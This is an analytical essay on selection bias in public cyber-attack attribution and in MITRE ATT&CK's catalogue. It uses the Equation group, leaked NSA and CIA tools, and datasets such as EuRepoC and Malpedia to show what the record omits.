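China, Russia, Iran and North Korea dominate nearly every public count. By October 2026, EuRepoC's *The Cyber Threat Landscape* listed 4,817 incidents since 2000, and most attributions in its tracker are to these four countries. The Odessa Journal's *China and Russia lead in the number of politically motivated cyberattacks* reports earlier totals for 2000 to 2023. Of 2,506 incidents, almost 12% were attributed to China, 11.6% to Russia, 5.3% to Iran and 4.7% to North Korea, while 45% had an unknown origin. The four countries account for about a third of all these incidents and roughly 60% of those with a known origin.

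EuRepoC can't correct for gaps in public reporting, because it depends on that reporting. Its *Global Dataset of Cyber Incidents* describes staff gathering information from over 220 sources and 600 Twitter accounts. EuRepoC's counts also depend on its own rules. Bund, Rottinger and Zettl-Schabath (2025), in *Cyber Conflict Briefing*, attribute part of the rise in recorded incidents since early 2023 to wider inclusion criteria. When a Chinese campaign exploits one flaw at many organisations, EuRepoC often counts it as one operation, since reports seldom name the victims. EuRepoC has only 34 attributed Chinese operations for 2025, and Rottinger and colleagues think that missing disclosures and attributions hide many of the victims.

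One explanation for the pattern is that these states attack more. They also attack in ways that others notice. North Korea steals cryptocurrency to raise money, which few governments need to do, and more than 69% of the operations that EuRepoC attributed to Russian actors in its 2025 data on the EU had a disruptive element. Incident responders also see many attacks from these states. In CERT-EU's *Threat Landscape Report 2025*, attackers linked to China account for the largest share of attributable activity, closely followed by those linked to Russia. But CERT-EU relied on assessments by its partners, so its ranking is only partly independent of the reporting it might confirm.

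The other explanation is that Western companies look for intrusions by these states and seldom publish on Western operations. Actors in the United States, including security companies, make more of the attributions in EuRepoC's data than actors in any other country. Within the EU, Slovakia has the most because one large security company has its headquarters there, so a single company's location can change the pattern of who accuses whom. Companies also have little commercial reason to expose operations by their own government or its allies, who may be their customers.

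EuRepoC's briefing for the second quarter of 2026 says that the conflict between Iran, the United States, Israel and the Gulf states heavily influenced the incidents it recorded. Its list of suspected countries of origin includes Iran, China, North Korea, Russia, Belarus, the Philippines and Vietnam, but neither the United States nor Israel. It is very unlikely that two of the world's most capable cyber powers carried out no operations during a war. Their operations may be among the unattributed incidents, or the victims may have kept them secret.

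Peacetime lists have similar gaps. When Lab52, part of a Spanish company, checked the ThaiCERT list in 2020, it found no group from Germany or Spain, and Israel appeared only jointly with the United States. Kaspersky had exposed a sophisticated group called Careto in 2014 without naming a country. In 2025 TechCrunch reported, citing former Kaspersky employees, that the company's researchers had privately concluded that Careto worked for the Spanish government.

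Both explanations are probably correct, and no public data can show how much each contributes. The record is good evidence that the four states run many operations, but weak evidence that they run several times as many as the United States and its allies. The gap in reporting on American and allied operations matters less to an American or European organisation concerned mainly with Chinese and Russian espionage than to an Iranian ministry.

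### Reports from Russian and Chinese companies

Companies outside the Western market provide a partial check on Western bias, since they answer to different customers and governments. Kaspersky is one of the largest sources in the collection that Yuldoshkhujaev and colleagues studied. North Korean and Russian groups are still among the most prominent attackers in that collection, which is some evidence that Western bias doesn't fully explain their prominence. However, the researchers did not compare attackers by publisher, so the prominence of these groups may come mainly from Western reports.

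Kaspersky has also published on operations that Western companies had missed or left unreported, including Operation Triangulation and those of the Equation group. The FSB blamed the United States for Triangulation on the day Kaspersky announced its discovery.

Chinese companies have been more willing than Kaspersky to name the United States. In 2020 Qihoo 360 accused the CIA of spying on Chinese airlines, research institutes and government agencies for 11 years. In 2022 Pangu Lab attributed a backdoor called Bvp47 to the Equation group. Both companies relied on leaked American hacking tools and files, which suggests that they would have struggled to identify the attacker without the leaks. Their accusations also suit the Chinese government, much as Western reports on China suit Western governments, so readers have to judge them by their technical evidence.

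Kaspersky, Qihoo 360 and the Chinese company Tencent supply few of the attacker names that analysts use. Roa and colleagues could match 1,307 attacker names to a known naming scheme. About 90% of these came from organisations in the United States, while the three companies together supplied 51, or 4%. These shares partly reflect which catalogues the researchers used, and a company can publish many reports without inventing names. But an analyst who works from the usual catalogues will mostly see names chosen by American companies.

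The companies also see increasingly separate sets of victims. Many Western technology companies stopped selling in Russia after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, and in 2024 the US government banned new sales of Kaspersky's software. American companies now have fewer sensors in Russia, where American operations are likely to leave traces, and Kaspersky has fewer in the United States, where it might have detected some Russian operations.

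## How MITRE selects and maps published reports

MITRE's analysts use only a small part of what companies and governments publish. The April 2024 release of ATT&CK drew on 930 threat report URLs, while a larger public catalogue of malware and attackers listed 15,699 ten months later. MITRE also adds only part of the content of the reports it accepts.

### Which sources MITRE accepts

In the 2020 revision of the design paper, Strom and colleagues say that every technique on a group page should have a reference to an open source that explains how the group used it, so that readers can trace the claim and judge the source themselves. Analysts should prefer an original report to someone else's summary. Company blogs are a common source, but a personal blog or Twitter post is acceptable if the analysts consider it reliable.

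The analysts ask six questions to judge a source's reliability. Is the source consistent with itself and with other evidence? Has it been reliable before? Do other analysts use and respect it? Does it contain spelling or grammatical errors? Does the writer give evidence, state how confident they are and admit gaps? Do other sources corroborate it?

These questions help keep out bad reporting, but they also favour established companies that write in good English. A new firm in Central Asia that published one accurate report on an intrusion nobody else had seen would have no track record, few readers and no corroboration. But MITRE doesn't treat the questions as strict conditions. For example, its page on the AI-orchestrated campaign of 2025 is based only on Anthropic's report.

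MITRE also refuses to use leaked or classified information from any company or government as a basis for threat intelligence. This fits the rule on traceability, because readers couldn't openly check a classified source. What an intelligence agency knows about a foreign attacker therefore can't support a group page until the agency publishes it. Leaks are among the few sources on American operations. Strom and colleagues don't explain how to treat a public report that relies on leaked files, as Qihoo 360's and Pangu Lab's reports did.

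### Techniques without a public incident

The rules for the list of techniques are looser than those for group pages. Strom and colleagues distinguish four kinds of evidence that can support a technique:

- **Reported:** a public source describes attackers using it.
- **Reported, non-public:** a private source describes attackers using it, and public sources show only that the technique exists.
- **Underreported:** attackers are probably using it, but the people who know can't easily say so, for example because they would expose how they found out. MITRE weighs the credibility of whoever supplies the information.
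- **Unreported:** no source, public or private, shows an attacker using it. This may be new research that red teams, the testers who imitate attackers, have already adopted. MITRE weighs how useful the technique would be to attackers and how likely they are to use it.

Suppose a bank discovers intruders hiding their malware in an unusual way and tells MITRE in confidence. If a researcher has already demonstrated the method at a conference, MITRE can add the technique without mentioning the bank, but it can't add it to the intruders' group page without a public reference to their use of it. For Linux and macOS, where companies report fewer intrusions by persistent attackers, MITRE may also use general reports of attacks if the methods resemble those of persistent attackers.

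The technique list is therefore less biased than the group pages, which also leave out unnamed attackers. It is unclear how much less, because technique entries have no field showing which of the four kinds of evidence supported them.

MITRE has since narrowed this route in its stated policy. On its *Contribute* page, as of July 2026, the team says it doesn't add hypothetical techniques, laboratory demonstrations or behaviour that only red teams have used, which rules out most of the "unreported" kind. Contributors can still offer "references or other evidence" of real use, so private evidence may count. The page also refers contributors to the design paper, which contains the older, more permissive rule.

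The ATT&CK team prioritises commonly used behaviour and groups of broad relevance, which makes sense for a catalogue with a large audience and a small staff. But a method that a state uses against only a few targets is neither common nor relevant to most readers, so the team may leave it out even after someone has detected it and published a report on it.

### From a sentence to an entry

MITRE teaches analysts to map a report in five steps. *Introducing MITRE ATT&CK for Cyber Threat Intelligence Training* (Pennington, 2024) uses the example of malware that connects to a server on port 1913 through SOCKS5, a protocol for relaying traffic, and then waits for instructions. The analyst first finds this behaviour in the report and then researches the protocol and the port. Because the malware waits for instructions, the attacker's goal is command and control. The analyst then maps the use of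 SOCKS5 to the technique Non-Application Layer Protocol and the use of port 1913 to Non-Standard Port.

In the last step, the analyst compares the result with a colleague's. In Pennington's teaching example, two analysts agree on three techniques and differ on the rest. The example doesn't measure how often analysts disagree, but it shows that the techniques on a page depend partly on who read the report.

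Strom and colleagues tell analysts not to fill in what a report leaves out. If a company writes that malware communicated over ordinary web traffic but doesn't give the port, the analyst shouldn't assume the usual port 80, because attackers sometimes choose others. If the wording is too vague to identify a sub-technique, the example goes under the broader technique. This caution prevents false entries, but when a company removes details to protect a client, it may also keep techniques out of ATT&CK.

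Under another rule, a group's page should list what the attackers did themselves, while anything their malware did without their involvement belongs on the malware's page. A group that automates a task can therefore have fewer techniques on its page than one that types the same commands by hand.

MITRE also has to decide how finely to divide behaviour. SQL injection, in which an attacker sends database commands through a badly built web form, is very common but has no entry of its own. Strom and colleagues treat it as a variant of Exploit Public-Facing Application, the technique of breaking in through a program exposed to the internet. They considered whether intruders also use it to move around inside networks, but found little data. The same broad technique covers exploiting a flaw nobody else knows about and exploiting one the software's maker fixed a year ago, so the entry alone doesn't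 show how difficult the break-in was.

### The biases MITRE teaches its users

MITRE warns about bias in its own training. Pennington, who also helped write the design paper, describes four biases in the sources behind ATT&CK's examples:

- **Availability bias:** a company's reports and attributions lean towards the behaviour it sees regularly.
- **Visibility bias:** its data cover only what its sensors pick up.
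- **Victim bias:** whether it writes a report depends on how interesting the victim is and how willing the victim is to let the story out.
- **Novelty bias:** marketing and the impact of an attack influence which reports it produces, so a new group gets more attention than one that others have often described.

Analysts who use ATT&CK also add biases. They tend to recognise techniques they already know, and they find an unusual method more memorable than another group using PowerShell.

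According to one slide, 92% of the reports behind the technique examples on group pages came from security vendors, 5% from the press and 3% from governments. These percentages most likely describe ATT&CK in 2020 or earlier. Although the slides have a 2024 copyright notice, the module that contains the figure is dated November 2020, and the same lesson uses technique numbers that MITRE retired when it reorganised the catalogue that year. The government share may have grown since then, because joint government advisories were among the larger sources for the 2024 and 2025 campaigns that Hagen studied.

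Security companies do much of the investigating, so a high vendor share doesn't prove distortion. It does mean there were few other sources to offset the companies' commercial reasons for choosing some cases over others. Pennington advises users to work with other analysts and add different sources, including their own data. A defender's own logs are useful for finding common attacks that vendors didn't think worth writing up, but they help less against a careful spy, whom the defender's sensors may also have missed.

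### ATT&CK beside a larger catalogue

*From IOCs to Group Profiles* (Saha, Lindorfer and Caballero, 2025) measures how selective ATT&CK is by comparing it with Malpedia, a catalogue of malware and attackers hosted by the German research institute Fraunhofer FKIE. The paper uses ATT&CK v15.1, current from April to October 2024 according to MITRE's *Version History*, and Malpedia as it stood in February 2025. It matches groups and software that shared a name or alias.

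| | ATT&CK v15.1 | Malpedia | In both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups | 152 | 800 | 145 |
| Software | 794 | 3,367 | 498 |
| Addresses of threat reports | 930 | 15,699 | 522 |
| Websites those reports came from | 218 | 2,002 | 194 |

Malpedia had more than five times as many groups as ATT&CK and almost 17 times as many report addresses. It included nearly all of ATT&CK's groups but only 56% of its report addresses, so neither catalogue has a complete set of published reports. Malpedia is also a biased basis for comparison, because its contributors too depend on what others choose to publish. It lists software for only 220 of its 800 groups, and some of the 800 may be the same attackers under different names.

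Saha and colleagues conclude that ATT&CK should take in more reports and let users filter out the unreliable ones. That would reduce the bias from MITRE's choice of sources, but MITRE's small staff would have far more to read. ATT&CK gives more detail than Malpedia on the groups it covers. It lists techniques for 148 of its 152 groups, whereas Malpedia has no list of techniques.

However, the amount of detail varies widely. The average group had 23.2 techniques (counting sub-techniques, as the study does throughout) and the median group had 14. A quarter had seven or fewer, while North Korea's Lazarus had 92. A training exercise in Pennington's course marks 21 techniques and sub-techniques in one company's report on a single operation, so a group with only seven has almost certainly used others that nobody reported or MITRE didn't record.

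Of the 839 techniques in v15.1, 388 (46.3%) were linked to no group, 147 to exactly one and 287 to between two and 37. The other 17 were each linked to at least 38 groups, a quarter of all groups. Malicious File, in which the attacker persuades someone to open a harmful file, had the most, at 79. In the introduction to their paper, Saha and colleagues mistakenly give 46.3% as the proportion of techniques that do have a group, which should be 53.7%.

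The researchers see the 388 techniques as a sign that the group pages are incomplete. Some probably reflect missing observations, but MITRE's rules would produce many such techniques even if its analysts read every report perfectly. A technique may come from an unnamed attacker or private evidence, or appear only on a software page. MITRE also tracks the techniques used in campaigns separately from those it records directly for groups. Also, 202 of the 839 concern mobile devices or industrial systems, where public reports on named groups are probably scarcer.

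Techniques that ATT&CK links to only one group give clearer evidence of gaps. APT28 was the only group listed as using Network Denial of Service, in which attackers flood a network with traffic until it stops working. This is a common form of attack, and Saha and colleagues think other groups have probably used it. An analyst who took the catalogue literally might treat such an attack as a sign of APT28. Strom and colleagues advise against attributing an intrusion to a group based on techniques alone, since many groups share them.

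### Techniques left behind in the source reports

Many companies now put a table of ATT&CK technique numbers at the end of a report. Saha and colleagues downloaded 920 reports that ATT&CK cites and used software to search them for these numbers. They found numbers in only 122 (13.2%), covering 63 groups. Those 122 reports contained 470 different numbers, whereas ATT&CK linked only 451 techniques to any of its 152 groups. The researchers infer that MITRE's contributors don't extract techniques systematically.

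Retired technique numbers may have inflated the count of 470. When MITRE introduced sub-techniques in 2020, it replaced many older entries. For example, Uncommonly Used Port (T1065) became Non-Standard Port (T1571). A search for text formatted like a technique number would count these as two techniques if one report used the old number and another used the new one. Saha and colleagues don't describe removing retired numbers or converting them to their replacements.

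Nineteen retired numbers would be enough to undermine the comparison. If all 470 numbers were valid in v15.1, at least 19 must have been missing from the 451 that had a group. But with 19 or more retired, all the rest could be among the 451, and the totals would no longer prove that any were missing. Pennington's training slides alone contain three retired numbers, so 19 across 122 reports is quite possible.

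The same problem may affect two other results. In 541 Malpedia reports, the researchers found 626 technique numbers, of which 248 were not linked to any group in ATT&CK. Any retired number would be among the 248, since the current group pages no longer use it. When the researchers added the numbers from ATT&CK's own source reports, the count of groups with a unique technique rose from 52 to 60. A retired number that appeared in reports on only one group would look like a technique unique to that group.

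A better test would convert each old number to its successor and compare every report with the techniques MITRE took from it. The study makes one such comparison, using a 2022 report on a group called Lyceum. The report's table listed eight techniques, and ATT&CK had the same eight, which suggests that the contributor copied the table. The researchers also removed the table and asked GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, to find techniques in the text. It returned 11, of which two matched the table, two were correct but not in the table, and seven were wrong.

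The two additions show that both the company and MITRE's contributor had missed techniques in the text. One report can't show how often this happens, but it is stronger evidence of omission than the comparison of 470 with 451. The seven errors also show why MITRE couldn't have relied on that model alone.

### How many reports are enough

Different investigators see different parts of an operation, so MITRE's analysts need several reports to reconstruct it. In *Beyond Single Reports*, Haque, Hamer and colleagues (2026) studied how many reports automatic methods need before more reports stop helping. They tested 29 methods on 90 reports about the SolarWinds compromise, the backdoor planted in the XZ Utils compression software, and attacks on a flaw in the logging program Log4j.

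For each case, the researchers combined the techniques that each method extracted from the reports and compared them with a list made by human annotators. They started with the report from which the method had correctly extracted the most techniques, then added the others in descending order. Most methods found few additional techniques on the list after 5 to 15 reports, but language models needed 22 to 30 reports to reach that point on Log4j and XZ Utils. The reports that helped most tended to be long and technical, and many came from government agencies or large companies.

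These numbers are probably too low for ordinary work, because nobody knows in advance which reports will be the most informative. An analyst who read the reports in order of publication would usually need more. But a skilled analyst may get more out of each report than the software did. The best method scored 78.6% on SolarWinds but only 54.9% on XZ Utils, on a measure that combines the share of its answers that were right with the share of the techniques it found.

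ATT&CK v15.1 had an average of about six report URLs per group, and many groups must have had fewer, because reports concentrate on famous attackers. A group may also have run dozens of operations. If Haque and colleagues are roughly right about how many reports are needed for one campaign, most group pages rest on too few reports to describe the group's methods fully.

A technique list that has stopped growing as more reports are added may still omit much of what the attackers did. The annotators compiled their list from the same reports, so it contains only published techniques. Thirty reports that all rely on one company's investigation would also miss whatever that investigation missed. SolarWinds, XZ Utils and Log4j were famous enough to attract dozens of reports, whereas an espionage operation mentioned in one company's blog post may never be reported again.

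### State and criminal groups

ATT&CK has no field that marks a group as state-linked or criminal, so any count depends on a rule for reading MITRE's descriptions. The table below covers the first 49 groups in MITRE's alphabetical list, from admin@338 to Daggerfly, as it stood in February 2026 (v18.1, two major releases before the current one). A group counts as criminal only if its description points to money as the motive and mentions no possible link to a state or to espionage.

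| What the description contains | Groups | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A link to a government, including a suspected one | 17 | 35% |
| A home country but no government link, and no sign that the group is merely criminal | 18 | 37% |
| A purely financial motive | 5 | 10% |
| No home country, or a mixture too unclear to classify | 9 | 18% |

The first two rows together contain 35 groups (71%) that are probably state-linked. Of these, 17 are from China, nine from Iran, five from North Korea, three from Russia and one from Vietnam. The second row is less certain, because a group can spy from China without working for its government. The unclear cases include Cinnamon Tempest, a group in China that deploys ransomware but may really be after trade secrets.

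The full catalogue probably has a larger share of criminal groups than this sample. All the groups named APT and a number fall in this part of the alphabet, and analysts mostly use that label for state-linked attackers. Without those 18 groups, 18 of the remaining 31 (58%) are probably state-linked and five (16%) are criminal. Several groups named FIN and a number, a label for financially motivated attackers, come later in the list. State-linked groups are still very likely the majority, but the sample's 71% is too high an estimate for all 182 groups in the current release.

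MITRE has widened its coverage of criminals over time. Its 2020 definition of a group emphasised targeted, persistent activity, which the current definition doesn't require. In its October 2024 release notes, MITRE described its improvements to criminal coverage as "continued", so the effort had started earlier.

The catalogue grew from 152 groups in v15.1 to 182 in v20. Some techniques will have gained groups because MITRE added criminal groups that use them, even if no state attacker changed its methods. A security team that compares two releases to see how state attackers have changed their methods would first have to separate the newly added groups from those already there.

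## What ATT&CK records about the most capable state attackers

If careful operations rarely pass all four stages of selection, ATT&CK should contain little about the attackers who run them. The Equation group is the best public test of this. Kaspersky's *Equation Group* (2015) exposed the group after at least 14 years of activity, and perhaps almost 20, and described it as "probably one of the most sophisticated cyber attack groups in the world".

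Kaspersky didn't name a country, but outsiders soon linked the group to the National Security Agency (NSA), the United States' electronic spying agency. According to EFF, an American digital-rights organisation, the code names and abilities in Kaspersky's report closely matched NSA ones that *Der Spiegel* had already disclosed. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Equation Group* (2015) also raises the possibility of a joint effort with the NSA's closest allies. Much of the group's work was probably routine by the NSA's standards, but its rarest tools are among the few publicly documented ones that plausibly belong near OC5.

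### Four techniques

MITRE last modified the group's page, MITRE ATT&CK's *Equation* (2017), on 31 July 2026. It lists four techniques:

- Environmental Keying: the malware computes its decryption key from a detail of the target computer, so it can't unpack itself on any other machine.
- Hidden File System: the malware keeps its files in an encrypted store inside the registry, the database where Windows saves its settings.
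- Peripheral Device Discovery: the attackers' tools look up details of the hard drive.
- Component Firmware: the tools overwrite the drive's firmware.

The last two are consecutive steps of one attack. The page links to no software or campaigns and doesn't mention a country. According to its introduction, the group uses zero-day exploits (an exploit is code that takes advantage of a flaw), but the list has no technique for exploiting anything.

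In Saha and colleagues' count of the 2024 catalogue, the median group had 14 techniques and Lazarus had 92. The current Lazarus list is more than 20 times as long as Equation's, but the two names differ in scope. MITRE ATT&CK's *Lazarus Group* (2017) explains that public reports often use "Lazarus" for several North Korean units at once. Those units have also wiped computers and stolen money, which victims notice.

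### What Kaspersky described and the page omits

Equation usually attacked in two steps. A small program called DoubleFantasy checked whether the infected computer belonged to someone of interest. If it did, the attackers installed a larger platform, either EquationDrug or its successor GrayFish. Kaspersky's report covers these programs in detail, along with a worm called Fanny and several ways of infecting victims. At least eight of the behaviours it describes are missing from Equation's page, although ATT&CK has a suitable technique for each.

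| Behaviour in Kaspersky's report | Closest ATT&CK technique |
|---|---|
| GrayFish takes control of the computer before Windows starts | Bootkit |
| Fanny spreads on USB sticks | Replication Through Removable Media |
| Fanny carries commands to computers with no internet connection, and information back, in a hidden area of the stick | Communication Through Removable Media |
| The attackers replace CDs in the post with infected copies | Supply Chain Compromise |
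| Hacked web forums and advertisements infect selected visitors | Drive-by Compromise |
| Flaws in browsers and Java let the attackers run their code | Exploitation for Client Execution |
| Flaws in Windows, and in a legitimate driver, give the malware deeper control | Exploitation for Privilege Escalation |
| A plug-in records what the victim types | Keylogging |

Adding these eight techniques would triple Equation's list to 12, still below the median. The Lazarus page lists at least four of the eight, including Bootkit. Kaspersky considered Equation's bootkit more complex than any it had seen before, but someone comparing the two pages might conclude that Lazarus uses bootkits and Equation doesn't.

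Other companies have since added a good deal that is not on the ATT&CK page. Malpedia's *Equation Group* links 13 malware families to the group and lists later reports, including ones by Antiy, Trend Micro, Symantec, ESET and Pangu Lab. Kaspersky had collected only Windows malware, though it saw signs of a Mac version. Pangu Lab later described Bvp47, which runs on Linux. Check Point Research's *A Deep Dive into DoubleFeature, Equation Group’s Post-Exploitation Dashboard* (2021) describes a tool with versions for Linux and phones, another that sends data out through a computer's unused or disabled Wi-Fi card, and a driver that hides the attackers' program from anyone inspecting the machine.

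### Why the page is so short

This is partly because the group was hard to detect. Kaspersky came across it while studying Regin, a different spy platform, on a computer in the Middle East that at least five other state-linked groups had also infected. Kaspersky's products had blocked the group's Fanny malware in December 2008, more than six years before the company published anything on the group. Even in 2015 the researchers thought they were seeing a small part of the activity, because they had found only four major versions of DoubleFantasy, which had reached version 13. They counted just over 500 victims but guessed that there had been tens of thousands over the years, since the malware deletes itself. If so, they saw at most about one victim in 20.

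But researchers had already detected and published the eight behaviours in the table, so the omissions happened at MITRE. The rule that keeps automated behaviour on software pages can't fully explain them, because the group's page links to no software and the four techniques it lists are themselves things the malware did. MITRE's refusal to use leaked material may explain why the page omits the later findings by Check Point Research, which studied leaked tools. It may also explain why the page omits Bvp47, which Pangu Lab found on an infected computer but linked to the group with the help of leaked files. It can't explain the gaps in what MITRE took from Kaspersky's report, which came out 18 months before the leaks began.

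The page is more likely to be short because analysts have other priorities. Most ATT&CK users will never face the NSA, so an analyst with limited time has little reason to expand it. Turla, a highly skilled Russian group, has a much longer page. Skill and nationality are therefore hard to separate in this case. The four techniques listed for one American group show that a short list isn't evidence that a group uses few techniques, but they can't show how well ATT&CK describes the best Russian or Chinese operators.

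### What the leaks added

Leaks provide a second sample of state operations that doesn't depend on victims detecting them. In August 2016, an unidentified group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began releasing stolen NSA tools. BlackBerry's *Threat Spotlight* (2017) describes the group's largest release for Windows, a collection of exploits and hacking tools published on 14 April 2017.

Kaspersky had worked backwards from infected computers. The leak showed the same tools from the operator's side, including the control panel, the manuals and the agency's own names for the tools. EquationDrug turned out to be UnitedRake, and GrayFish was almost certainly KillSuit. The leak confirmed much of Kaspersky's analysis but also showed how much was missing from it. Check Point Research was still finding unfamiliar tools in the files four years later. According to internal notes on many of the tools,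 DoubleFeature, the framework's logging program, was the only way to confirm that they were on a machine. If that was true, an ordinary investigator would have missed them.

Vault 7 was a separate leak of internal CIA documents, which WikiLeaks began publishing in March 2017. The documents described tools for breaking into phones, smart televisions, Macs and routers, but contained little about victims. A month later, Symantec matched some of the tools to a group it called Longhorn, which had attacked about 40 targets in 16 countries. Symantec had been blocking Longhorn's malware for about three years by then, but hadn't published a report on the group. So at least some CIA operations had been detected but not publicly reported.

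One of the NSA exploits, EternalBlue, could take over a Windows computer through a flaw in file sharing. Within weeks of the April release, the WannaCry ransomware used it to spread around the world. The NotPetya attack of June 2017 used it too, and Packet Storm's *Kaspersky identifies mysterious APT mentioned in 2017 Shadow Brokers leak* adds a third outbreak, Bad Rabbit. ATT&CK has software pages for WannaCry and NotPetya, and both mention EternalBlue. The American and British governments blame North Korea for WannaCry and Russia for NotPetya. An NSA exploit therefore entered ATT&CK under the names of malware attributed to other countries, after they had used it in highly visible attacks.

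Some rivals had the tools much earlier. Check Point Research found that APT31, a Chinese group, was using a close copy of an Equation exploit by 2014, two years before the Shadow Brokers appeared. Lechtik and Grossman (2019), building on work by Symantec, examined APT3, another Chinese group that had variants of Equation tools before the 2017 release. Analysts recognised the resemblance only when they could compare these tools with the leaked originals. Kaspersky believed that Equation had itself captured an exploit from the attackers behind the 2009 Aurora campaign and reused it against government users in Afghanistan.

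### The rivals the NSA was tracking

The April 2017 release also contained a scanner that NSA operators ran on computers they had broken into, to check whether other countries' spies were already there. A rival might steal the agency's tools or carelessly expose the NSA's intrusion. The Intercept's *Leaked Files Show How the NSA Tracks Other Countries’ Hackers* (2018) reports that a team called Territorial Dispute built the scanner. According to the outlet's intelligence sources, the NSA set up the team after hackers believed to be Chinese stole designs for a new fighter aircraft in 2007.

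The scanner had 45 numbered signatures, each of which looked for a few telltale files or settings. It didn't name the attackers, and operators saw only short instructions, such as to pull back or ask for help. CrySyS Lab, a research group at Budapest University of Technology and Economics, tried to work out which attackers the numbers stood for. The team searched the web for each clue and compared the clue with the lab's own collection of about 150 terabytes of malicious programs, according to SecurityWeek's *NSA Used Simple Tools to Detect Other State Actors on Hacked Devices*.

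Many signatures matched attackers that companies had already written about, including APT28, Turla, Dark Hotel and the French-linked Animal Farm. The researchers could identify only a handful with certainty, though they had plausible guesses for many of the others. Some signatures matched no known attacker, and signature 32 looked like a possible new group. Press accounts of the study give no exact number of unknown groups. Such a count would be hard to produce because several of the 45 signatures may share an origin, and at least one looked for Stuxnet, the sabotage program that the United States and Israel are believed to have built.

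Researchers have put names to a few more since then:

- Signature 27 is DarkUniverse, which Kaspersky's *DarkUniverse* describes as active from 2009 to 2017. The company found it in 2018, at least five years after the NSA had a signature for it. Kaspersky thinks, with medium confidence, that it belongs to a set of activity known since 2013.
- Signature 37 led Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade to a group he named Nazar in 2020, a discovery covered in Sophos' *Shadow Broker leaked NSA files point to unknown APT group*.
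- fast16 is a sabotage program from 2005 that SentinelOne identified in 2026. It wasn't among the 45 signatures. Its name appeared in a separate list of drivers, next to a note telling operators there was nothing to see and to carry on.

Even attackers that eventually became public could go unreported for years after they were detected. The NSA seems to have been tracking some of Dark Hotel's tools in 2011, about three years before anyone published on the group.

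In principle, the NSA's list could be used to estimate how many attackers the public record misses. To use invented numbers, if companies had described 60 groups and the NSA tracked 40, with 30 on both lists, the companies would have found three quarters of the NSA's groups. If they had also found three quarters of all groups, the total would be 80. This calculation assumes that the two lists are independent, but they aren't. The NSA can read public reports, and a careless attacker is easier for everyone to find. Both effects increase the overlap and make the estimate of the total too low. Without a firm count of the groups on both lists, nobody can make even this flawed estimate from the real figures.

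### Twenty-one years undetected

fast16 is worth a closer look because it shows how a sabotage operation can stay out of the record for two decades. According to SentinelOne's *fast16*, the program waited for particular kinds of engineering software to run and then altered their calculations in the computer's memory. The best matches were packages for crash testing, structural analysis and modelling water. The results would have been slightly and consistently wrong. An engineer could have caught this by repeating the work on another computer, but the program also spread across the network, so the second computer might well have given the same wrong answer.

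Before installing itself, fast16 checked for 18 security products and stopped if it found any, so it avoided the machines whose data would later appear in threat reports. Somebody uploaded the main program to VirusTotal, a service that checks files with dozens of antivirus engines, nearly a decade before SentinelOne explained what it was. In 2026 only one engine flagged it, with low confidence. SecurityWeek reports evidence that the United States may have developed fast16, though nobody has established this.

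The file was available all that time, but analysts had no victim, incident or named attacker to connect it with. SentinelOne suspects that other important programs remain unrecognised in the same kind of collection.

### Does a broad technique cover an unseen method?

Defenders of ATT&CK can reply that none of this matters much, because each technique covers a broad class of behaviour and the catalogue doesn't need to contain every trick. An attacker with a new exploit still has to get in, stay in, find the data and carry it out, and there are only so many ways to do each. EternalBlue surprised most of the world in 2017, but attacking one computer from another through a flaw in a network service was an old idea, which ATT&CK lists as Exploitation of Remote Services. ATT&CK also has techniques for all eight behaviours missing from Equation's page, as well as for the disabled Wi-Fi card and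 the driver that hides a running program. A team that watches for the general behaviour may therefore detect a tool nobody has seen before.

Hard-drive firmware is a demanding test of this argument. A hard drive contains a small computer, whose firmware controls what the drive stores and returns. Equation's module replaced that firmware, so the attackers' code could survive a complete reinstallation of Windows and use a hidden storage area that formatting the disk wouldn't erase. Kaspersky recovered two versions of the module, apparently built in 2010 and 2013. The second could reprogram 12 categories of drive.

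Outside researchers publicly demonstrated similar attacks in 2013, as EFF pointed out, and Kaspersky's report followed in 2015. If the dates in the files are genuine, the attackers had a working version about three years before those demonstrations. A catalogue based on public knowledge would have been unlikely to list the technique then.

MITRE ATT&CK's *Pre-OS Boot* (2019) now covers malicious firmware in any component, so it would also apply to a method nobody has yet reported, such as an attack on a network card. A security team working through the full list will at least ask whether anyone could tamper with its drives. This benefit is the strongest part of the objection.

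The team gets much less help deciding what to do next. As of December 2025, the entry's two procedure examples were Equation, a group, and Cyclops Blink, malware that altered the firmware of network devices, including those made by WatchGuard. A ranking by number of groups counts only Equation, which puts the technique near the bottom.

The entry's only countermeasure is to update firmware regularly. Costin Raiu, who led Kaspersky's research team, had already explained why this might fail when he replied to a reader below Kaspersky's announcement of the group. He wrote that an update leaves some areas of the firmware unchanged, and that in one case it didn't work because the drive already had the latest version. There was a standard way to write firmware to a drive but none to read it back, so an owner couldn't easily check for changes. ATT&CK's suggestions for detection include looking for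 unexpected firmware updates and abnormal checksums, short codes used to check whether a file has changed. Looking for unexpected updates might catch the attack as it happens, but checksums are less reliable if they come from the drive, because altered firmware could return false ones.

The breadth of ATT&amp;CK's techniques makes the list useful as a set of things to think about. It doesn't make rankings based on group pages reliable, and marking "Component Firmware" as covered doesn't protect a team against the tool that Kaspersky found. A technique can also match an attack only loosely. Supply Chain Compromise is the nearest technique for the infected CDs, which scientists received by post after a conference in Houston. A team that had checked all its software suppliers might reasonably have marked that technique as covered without considering discs sent by post.

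### Do the best attackers need special methods?

A different defence of the catalogue came from the NSA. In January 2016 Rob Joyce, who ran the agency's hacking unit, Tailored Access Operations, gave a rare public talk, *Disrupting Nation State Hackers* (2016), on what most frustrates people who break into networks. He rejected the idea that states run on an "engine of zero-days" (quoted in Engadget's *Zero-day exploits aren't as important to the NSA as you think*, 2016). He argued that stealing passwords was more productive, and that persistence and focus would usually be enough against a large company.

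If he was right, the common techniques in ATT&CK are also the ones a top state service uses most. There are good reasons to believe him. A zero-day may stop working once someone detects it, whereas stolen passwords let spies such as Volt Typhoon pass as legitimate users for years. DarkUniverse arrived in targeted phishing emails, and fast16, despite its unusual purpose, spread through Windows file shares with default or weak passwords.

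The argument is stronger when an intrusion has many steps. An attacker who uses one extraordinary method and 20 ordinary ones gives the defender 20 chances to notice something familiar. A company that stops password theft, limits what each account can do and monitors its administrative tools is therefore harder for both the NSA and criminals to attack. The objection is right on this point, and it is a good reason to start with the techniques that ATT&CK shows as common.

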